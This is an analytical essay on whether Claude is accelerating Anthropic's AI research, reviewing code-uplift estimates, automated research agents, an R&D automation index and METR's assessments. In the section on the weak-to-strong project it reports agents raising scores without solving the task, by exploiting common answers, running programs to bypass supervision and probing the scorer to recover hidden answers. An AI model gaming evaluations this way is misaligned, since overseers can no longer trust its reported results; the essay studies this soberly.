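Moving the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changed the uplift by about 6% when researchers produced 8 times as much code, but at 45 times as much it more than triples the uplift. The two effects that cancelled before no longer do, at about 7.2 for the falling value of extra code and 3.8 for the free time, so the uplift depends heavily on how well code can substitute for other work. There is no limit on uplift with an elasticity of 2, but with an elasticity of 0.5 it can never exceed 4, however much code researchers produce, and 45 times the code already brings it close to that limit.

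These results fall on both sides of a doubling, so we can't tell from the new figure whether Anthropic has reached one. Rush's guesses about how much code is wordy or unimportant would reduce 45 times the code to 15 times as much real code, which in the simple model gives an uplift of 3.9 and a speedup of about 1.7. But both discounts probably matter more now, and the share of unimportant code has probably grown since the spring, because people tend to do the most useful extra work first. It is also unclear how much of the jump from 8 to 45 comes from a change in what the company counts.

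Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divide their time, as Kwa suggested for the earlier figure. An elasticity near 1 is the best guess if they still spend about half their time on code, but the lowest estimates are more likely if they now spend almost none.

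## How well Claude chooses ideas, experiments and uses of compute

Researchers who do almost no coding spend most of their time deciding what to try, interpreting results and competing for chips. Faster coding doesn't speed up this work, so any further gain depends on how much of it Claude can also do. The evidence is best for experiments whose goal someone else has set, and more limited for bigger decisions.

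### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

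Claude's success is hard to dispute, because Anthropic set the goal and the result was timed and checked. But Anthropic warns against treating the measured speedup as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A company's engineers will already have removed most of the obvious waste from the program that trains its largest model. If someone had made the test program 26 times as fast before Claude saw it, Claude's final version would count as only a twofold gain. Training a small model also doesn't require coordinating thousands of chips, which is much of what makes large training runs difficult.

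The comparison with a person is also limited because it stops at eight hours. For the chip-code test in its February system card, Anthropic estimated that an expert could reach a 300-fold speedup in about 40 hours, so people can get much further on this kind of problem in a week. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because every model started from the same program.

An outside test produced a much smaller number, partly because it measured something else. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own active time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot only compared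 the two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI. It does suggest that people may get results less than twice as quickly with a new model even if that model is far better at speeding up programs.

Models have also become good at repeating other people's research. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives a published paper's code and data and must rerun the analysis and get the same results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached roughly the maximum score fifteen months later. This work is useful in any laboratory, but other researchers had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and found the answer.

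### Agents that designed their own experiments

Claude did more of the thinking in a project Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of how people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are. Researchers study this by training a large, strong model on examples labelled by a smaller, weaker one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to do better than the weak one.

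They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the best possible score is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

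The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 0.97 within five days. They worked 800 hours in total, and their computing and model time cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, trained models, and posted their findings to a shared forum. One of their methods asks the strong model each question in several forms, uses the answers to estimate when the teacher is likely wrong, and corrects the labels before training. This method recovered 0.78. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, though a few seemed alien. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Checking the solutions took the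 researchers far less time than devising them would have.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates Claude's advantage as a researcher. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also build on the people's implementations, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes their five days as "further" days. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. A company might not care, since agent-hours are inexpensive and it got a better answer within a week. But no one tested how well two people would do with 800 hours and the freedom to try anything.

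People also supplied the problem, the data, the models, the scoring rule and a rough starting direction for each agent. The starting directions mattered a lot, because Opus 4.6 was good at pursuing a direction but poor at spreading a team's effort across different ones. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without starting directions, and those agents soon crowded into a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Asking Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked much worse. The ideas clustered around the same few themes, and many that sounded principled failed in practice.

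Claude was better at planning individual experiments. In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues made the agents follow a fixed sequence from idea to plan to full training run, and the agents did worse than when they had no set procedure. Without one, they first ran quick tests that used little compute, and ran full training only if the idea's premise held up. Experienced researchers also work this way, and it is part of research judgement, even though someone else had defined success.

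The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher or the strong student. They also recovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues predicted none of this. They used the chat task for the main result because it was harder to cheat on, but that task also let the agents submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from keeping whatever happened to do well on that test.

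There is some evidence that the ideas work beyond that test. When the researchers tried two of them on the mathematics and coding tasks, the best one worked on both and the other worked only on mathematics. But the models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they set it up badly, and they had tried only one way of reading the model's preferences. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't work on large models, but a company can improve its products only with ideas that work in its production training.

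Wen and colleagues question how much research taste matters if the only goal is a good result, because trying many different ideas may work as well as choosing them carefully. They also conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing the evaluations that agents try to score well on.

### Choosing the next step

Most research judgement consists of smaller decisions, such as what to check next when a result looks wrong. To test how well Claude makes these decisions, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work before that moment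 and asked what they would do next.

Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the model being tested had suggested the better step. Across 129 such moments, it rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, above the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person could have done better, so this result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models. It also ran the test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

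The two results together give a rough idea of how Claude would do across a whole session. If one in four of a researcher's choices were detours and the rest were strong, Claude's suggestion would be better about 31% of the time (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%). For Claude's suggestion to be better half the time, about two thirds of the researcher's choices would have to be detours, a rate few laboratories would accept. This is only an illustration, because real sessions also contain many middling choices, which neither sample covers.

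The judge knew that the researcher's choice had failed in the first set and succeeded in the second, but nobody tried Claude's suggestions. An untried idea looks good when the alternative is known to have failed and risky when it is known to have succeeded, so the 64% is probably too high and the 20% too low.

A Claude judge might also prefer suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic ran the second set to check for this, and the low figure there rules out a judge that always favours Claude. The judge could still have a milder preference, but that would probably affect Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview about equally, so it matters less for the rise from 51% to 64%. With 129 moments, chance alone could move each figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. The rise is some of the most direct evidence for the argument that research judgement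 will improve as other skills have, though Anthropic calls it only an early signal.

Claude could be useful as an adviser even if its suggestion were better only a third of the time, as long as the researcher could tell which third. That may be difficult, because people tend to go along with the agent they are working with. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The agent favoured a randomly assigned option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time or less.

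The analysts weren't AI researchers, and they may have thought it sensible to let the agent choose between reasonable options. Still, the trial complicates the claim that people make the important decisions at Anthropic. If a researcher approves whatever Claude recommends, Claude's judgement largely determines the result, even though the researcher is formally in charge.

### Deciding what to measure

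METR came closer than anyone else to testing the skill that Wen and colleagues consider the new bottleneck. METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours. Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

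Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

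The models were improving at designing evaluations, however. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would want to run, which would reconcile these ratings with the finding that none of the designs was useful.

People also struggle to design evaluations that a model can't game. The researchers on the weak-to-strong project put substantial effort into making their tasks resistant to cheating, and the agents still cheated in ways they didn't expect. So METR's standard was demanding, and a model that fell short of it might be no worse than many human researchers. But in November, people still had to design a good score for agents to aim at.

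The test leaves out most other research decisions, such as which project to start or when to abandon one. It also relies on the opinions of METR's staff, which are harder to reproduce than a measured time. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks like these. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that AI lags on open-ended work, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the results.

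Two other organisations found a similar gap when they tested models on their own work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original, easier-to-check tasks, according to Newsroom America. The research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

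People disagree about what explains the gap at OpenAI. Two possible reasons are poor judgement and missing context. An employee knows why a colleague wanted a chart and what went wrong with the last one, but a model may not have that information. Missing context would be much easier to fix, because a company can give an agent access to its documents and discussions.

### The R&D Automation Index

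None of these tests measures how much of Anthropic's everyday research Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure this with the R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September 2026. The index uses a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from AL0 to AL5, that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. AI plays no part in a task at AL0, then assists, collaborates and leads as the levels rise, and works with no human involvement at AL5. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

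To build the index, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks in model research and development. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

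By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, including around two thirds at collaboration itself, and none was fully autonomous.

Claude can lead a task, and so reach AL4, without choosing what to research, because a person still gives the instruction. If someone asked it to find out why a model does badly on long documents, Claude could plan the investigation, run it and write it up with hardly any help, without having decided that long documents were worth studying. The 26% is therefore not the share of research directions that Claude chose. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) uses "leading" in a stronger sense, describing a risk that AI moves from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions,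 such as which direction AI research should take.

A single percentage also doesn't show which work Claude leads. Claude could lead a quarter of all research and development without leading any of the decisions that matter most. For example, choosing the design of the next model affects the company far more than cleaning a dataset, though both count as research and development.

Ratings from Anthropic's own models may be unreliable for several reasons. Claude's work leaves complete logs, whereas a researcher who settles a question over lunch may leave no record, so a judge working from documents could give Claude too much credit. The judge could also give Claude too little credit when someone posts a result without mentioning that Claude produced it. Using a second Claude model as the judge separates the investigation from the verdict, but similar models may make similar mistakes. Anthropic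 could check the ratings with fairly little effort by asking the people who did the work to rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks. In September it planned to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as this one.

If the method's bias is constant, it affects February and August alike, which makes the rise more credible than the level. But the share of tasks above a threshold can rise very quickly while the typical task changes much less. Suppose Claude has to do at least 80% of a task to lead it, and that in February it did about 60% of almost every task. If its contribution averaged 75% by August and varied from task to task, a quarter of the tasks might have reached 80%. The index would have risen from almost nothing to 25%, although people's average share of the work had fallen only from 40% to 25%.

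That makes the index risky to extrapolate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The first part seems possible, since so much of the work is already collaborative and Claude could come to lead it next. The second requires Claude to work entirely without people, which it didn't do in August for any of the work Anthropic measured. The remaining tasks are also likely to be harder to automate than the ones Claude took over first.

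An outside assessment by METR is consistent with the index on autonomy. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

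### Deciding how to use the chips

Anthropic pointed out in June that running an experiment now takes its staff almost no time but still uses compute. Deciding which experiments are worth the compute has therefore become a larger part of researchers' work.

Along with the index, Anthropic published a measure of its compute use from 13 to 20 July 2026, including how much went to safety research as opposed to other AI research and development. IT之家 reports the company's caution that safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't represent the effort that goes into it. A single week can also mislead, because the split would change if one large training run started or ended a few days later. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's explanation that it chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.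 Outsiders could check it if companies ever agreed to slow down.

Records of how compute was allocated don't show who made the decisions. In June, Anthropic still said people were better than Claude at choosing which problems matter, and that choice largely determines which projects get compute. Claude can influence the decision without making it, for example by summarising the results that a manager relies on. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well Claude would allocate a company's compute.

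The closest evidence comes from the weak-to-strong project, where the agents decided what to run. They tended to test an idea with little compute before running full training, which is good allocation on a small scale. Wen and colleagues also expect an agent to learn more from a failed run than a simple search program would. The program has only a bad score to go on and may abandon the whole idea, whereas an agent can read the training logs, find that one setting was wrong, fix it and try again. But people set the task and supplied the compute, and the agents didn't have to weigh the project against anyone else's.

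Larger decisions depend on guessing which results from small models will hold for big ones. A team with 1,000 chip-days for the month could run 100 small trials, ten medium ones or a single large one. The 100 small trials are the best choice if they predict large results well, because they cover the most ideas. Otherwise, the team may spend the whole month choosing the wrong idea. In the weak-to-strong project, approaches that used reinforcement learning mostly failed, so an agent that distributed chips according to those results would have given them none. Wen and colleagues think the small models were too weak for these approaches and that they might work on more capable models.

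Someone could test how well Claude chooses research by giving Claude and a group of experienced researchers the same proposals and budget, running the projects each chose, and comparing the resulting models. The test would be affordable with small models, but it would leave out the hardest part of the decision, which is predicting what will work at full size. Including that part would mean paying for two research programmes with frontier models.

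## Whether Anthropic's progress has sped up, and why

No matter how people and Claude divide the work of choosing experiments, the result should show up in how fast Anthropic's models improve. An evaluator can measure that pace without judging anyone's research decisions. But a faster pace wouldn't prove that AI caused the speedup, because progress also speeds up when a company hires or adds chips faster than before, or finds a better way to train models.

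### From benchmark scores to a speedup

One benchmark can't track progress for long, because once a model answers 97% of the questions correctly, its successor has almost no room to improve. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes each model has a level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and calculates the levels that best fit all the results. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if nobody has tested it on the easy ones.

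Anthropic has its own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, Todd guessed that this version contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, than Epoch's does. He thought mathematics had more influence on the highest scores in Epoch's version.

A score such as 153 means little on its own. To get a speedup, an analyst fits one straight line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models after it, then divides the slopes:

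speedup = points gained per year after the date ÷ points gained per year before it

The estimated speedup can depend heavily on when the trend is assumed to have changed. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two results from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend changed with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speedup of 1.86 times. If it changed with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a speedup of 4.28 times. The larger figure covers only two months after the change, so it depends almost entirely on how well Mythos Preview did.

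The scale can also distort the result. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 120, 135 and 165. The yearly gain has doubled from 15 points to 30. But the last score depends on how much harder the hardest benchmarks are than the rest, which nobody can observe directly. If they are only slightly harder, the same test results might give the last model a score of 153. The yearly gain would then have grown from 15 points to 18, a speedup of 1.2 times rather than 2.

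### A striking leap, and its causes

Anthropic described Mythos Preview's results as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6, but judged that AI's help fell well short of a sustained doubling of the pace of progress and that the gains were concentrated in carrying out engineering work. According to a passage that the Hacker News user andsoitis appears to have taken from the system card, Anthropic attributed the faster trend to specific advances its researchers made without meaningful help from the models they had at the time.

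In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees said several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes a passage saying that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Because Anthropic followed up only claimed successes, it could find exaggerated claims but not contributions that nobody had noticed, a bias it acknowledged.

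Opinion inside Anthropic had shifted since February, when no one in the final count expected Opus 4.6 to replace a junior researcher soon. Todd reports that in a new survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already do so, and another four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents.

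Todd asked whether the jump was the start of an acceleration. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview had made about six months of progress in two. He considered four explanations:

- The jump might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was much bigger, and no company can keep making such increases at that rate.
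- Models might have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that carry over to ever longer tasks.
- AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

He thought a fluke or a burst of compute was the most plausible explanation. Drawing on Greenblatt's sceptical estimate, he put the gain in researchers' productivity at around 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, far short of a tripling. Researchers also develop each model with the help of earlier ones, so Mythos Preview could be extremely useful to them without having contributed to its own high score.

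Outsiders estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend for the industry. Todd first thought this meant Epoch's index and Anthropic's disagreed, but a reader pointed out that both comparisons used Anthropic's scores. Someone had converted them to Epoch's scale to compare the model with OpenAI's and Google's. So Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's own past trend, but about where one would expect a leading company's next model to be. That fits the idea that Anthropic was catching up.

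### Just below two

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Webull reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer showed improvements in the models.

METR read a private version of the same document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

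A company progressing at 1.97 times its earlier pace makes what used to be two years of progress in a year and about six days. Anthropic's public statement that progress was "not yet twice as fast" was accurate, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

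In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model was still well below the ability of its human researchers and engineers. The company's progress could double even while its models remain below that level.

### What METR saw

In September, before its November assessment, METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model, and whether the model would do so now. It had ten working days of access and tested the model on five tasks, including a limited-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Such tests measure a model's abilities but not how fast a company's research is moving.

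METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for the larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team equalled two and a half full-time people and did about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

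The material METR saw included headcount, measures of AI use, the training compute Anthropic had used in each area, data on the different stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

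Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

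That reason is believable, since a good explanation of why one company sped up would help its rivals. It also means the redactions weaken METR's conclusion about the cause more than its conclusion about the pace, for which METR could publish an estimate based on the index.

### How much faster

METR compared the models that Anthropic developed after October 2025 with those from March 2024 to October 2025:

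| Basis of METR's estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. According to Brinsa, changing the assumptions about difficulty produced the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team, but not all, shared the overall judgement of about 2.

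Including unreleased models made a lasting speedup more credible. With only public models, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise much the same. A company that jumps six months ahead of its old trend and then returns to its old pace will still be six months ahead two years later, while one that doubles its pace will be two years ahead by then. Mowshowitz says that adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, because they continued the steeper trend.

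The data may contain both a jump and a change in slope. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it matched a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. With so few models, it is hard to choose between this and METR's single change of slope, but both imply that Anthropic sped up.

The lower figure, 1.4, is harder to interpret, and Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them distorts the comparison and 1.9 is the better figure. METR also warned that Anthropic had improved fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster.

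Todd's first explanation for Mythos Preview, that it was a fluke, now looks much less likely than it did in the spring, because later models stayed on the faster trend. Anthropic could still have been catching up. A company that is behind can improve quickly for a while by adopting what others have already worked out, but eventually it has to slow down or take the lead.

### Chips, hiring and new ways to train

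METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, so the old trend includes the effect of steady growth. Compute could explain a steeper trend only if it grew faster, which METR could check against internal records. The finding weakens Todd's idea of an unusually large training run as an explanation for the whole year. It is less conclusive about compute for experiments, which also helps researchers find improvements and can increase without larger final training runs.

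One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Here too, only hiring above the old trend can explain an acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as many researchers as that trend predicted, and the new ones were as productive as the rest, the formula Greenblatt uses for research speed would make research about 1.46 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, with experiment compute unchanged. In practice the effect would be smaller, because new employees take time to learn the work and large teams spend more time coordinating. Hiring could therefore explain a good part of a 1.4-fold acceleration, but could not easily explain a twofold one.

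A new training method is the most serious alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for Anthropic's speedup. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR published its assessment. The pace of progress in the industry's best models roughly doubled in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The blogger argues that this doubling reflected an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then took the lead, and that Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same amount, and Anthropic's acceleration might simply be the effect of the same training method arriving later.

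Other evidence fits the first half of this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently driven by reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because agents then were too weak to help much. If the blogger is right that OpenAI's faster trend stayed roughly straight afterwards, a training method can keep progress fast for a long time without help from AI. So the shape of Anthropic's trend can't show what caused it.

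Data on where the gains came from could test this idea. If large-scale reasoning training were responsible, the improvement should be concentrated in reinforcement learning and should have begun when Anthropic expanded that training. METR saw data on both reinforcement learning and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the blogger's explanation could be right about the start of the acceleration. Readers can't check how well that explanation fits the rest of the year.

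Benchmark tuning, unlike the other causes, would make the acceleration partly an illusion. A company that trains its models on tasks very like those in the index will raise its score more than its models' general ability. This would exaggerate the speedup if tuning increased after October 2025, but not if the company had always done it to the same extent, since both slopes would then be too steep. METR listed overfitting to benchmarks among the things that could have made its estimate too high, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

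### How much of it is AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain and said it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves.

The interviews suggest how AI could have such an effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run. With AI's help, staff were now testing far more ideas. The polls are weaker evidence. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight because few people had probably thought hard before voting.

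The 80% refers to the added speed. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI would supply 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's formulas then give the researcher uplift that this would take:

| Overall speedup | Speedup from AI, at 80% of the gain | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
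| 3 | 2.6 | 9.3 |

An uplift of 4.2 is high but possible. It is well above the 1.5 to 2.5 that best fits the evidence from the spring, when each engineer produced eight times as much code. By October, Anthropic's share filing put that multiple at 45, which implies an uplift of about 3.7 to 12. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, arrives at a higher number in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She calculates that doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now because researchers have used up the easier improvements sooner. She notes that this is close to the staff's own figure of 12. The match is weak support, because people's estimates of how fast they work tend to exceed the value of what they produce.

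The spring figures also suggest that AI's share of the speedup was once much smaller. An uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 would have made progress about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, while the index was rising at about 1.9 times its old rate. On those figures, AI would have accounted for between a fifth and a half of the speedup. This agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more at first.

But if AI is now the main cause of the speedup, as METR thinks, and the new trend has been roughly straight, as nostalgebraist finds, then the other factors must have faded about as quickly as AI's contribution grew. That could happen, because a new training method yields its biggest gains early, but it would still be something of a coincidence. A simpler explanation is that whatever sped Anthropic up in late 2025 still accounts for most of the speedup. METR may have had good evidence against this, but Anthropic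 redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Researchers who reach a conclusion they didn't expect are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for. That is some reason to trust their reading of the hidden evidence, but it can't replace seeing the evidence itself.

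Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Different baselines may explain part of the disagreement. Since July, the policy's baseline has been the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace 1.2 times that average, METR's 1.9 would be a speedup of only about 1.6 by the policy's measure.

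### Tasks with clear answers

According to AP's (2026) summary, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR itself made the narrower claim that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

An index of benchmarks measures only the abilities its benchmarks test. If a model goes from fixing 60% of software faults to fixing 90%, with a program checking each fix, its score rises even if it is no better at deciding which faults are worth fixing. The gap between tested and untested abilities may also grow as progress speeds up, because training and coding agents both work best where a program can grade the result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but says it is unclear how well the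 finding applies to more complex work.

Some of the gains probably carry over to open-ended work, but nobody has shown that general ability has also been improving twice as fast.

Todd's favourite evidence outside benchmarks was revenue, because customers have little reason to pay for a high score that doesn't help them. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course for 8-fold growth in early 2026. This isn't clear evidence of acceleration, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total increased. If one company with revenue of 90 grows 3.5-fold a year and another with revenue of 10 grows tenfold, their total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, even though each company's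 growth rate stays the same.

He also watched the price of renting chips, which should rise if each chip can do more valuable work. The price had typically fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Rising demand for coding agents would be enough to cause that, however fast the models were improving.

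## Whether faster AI research can keep accelerating itself

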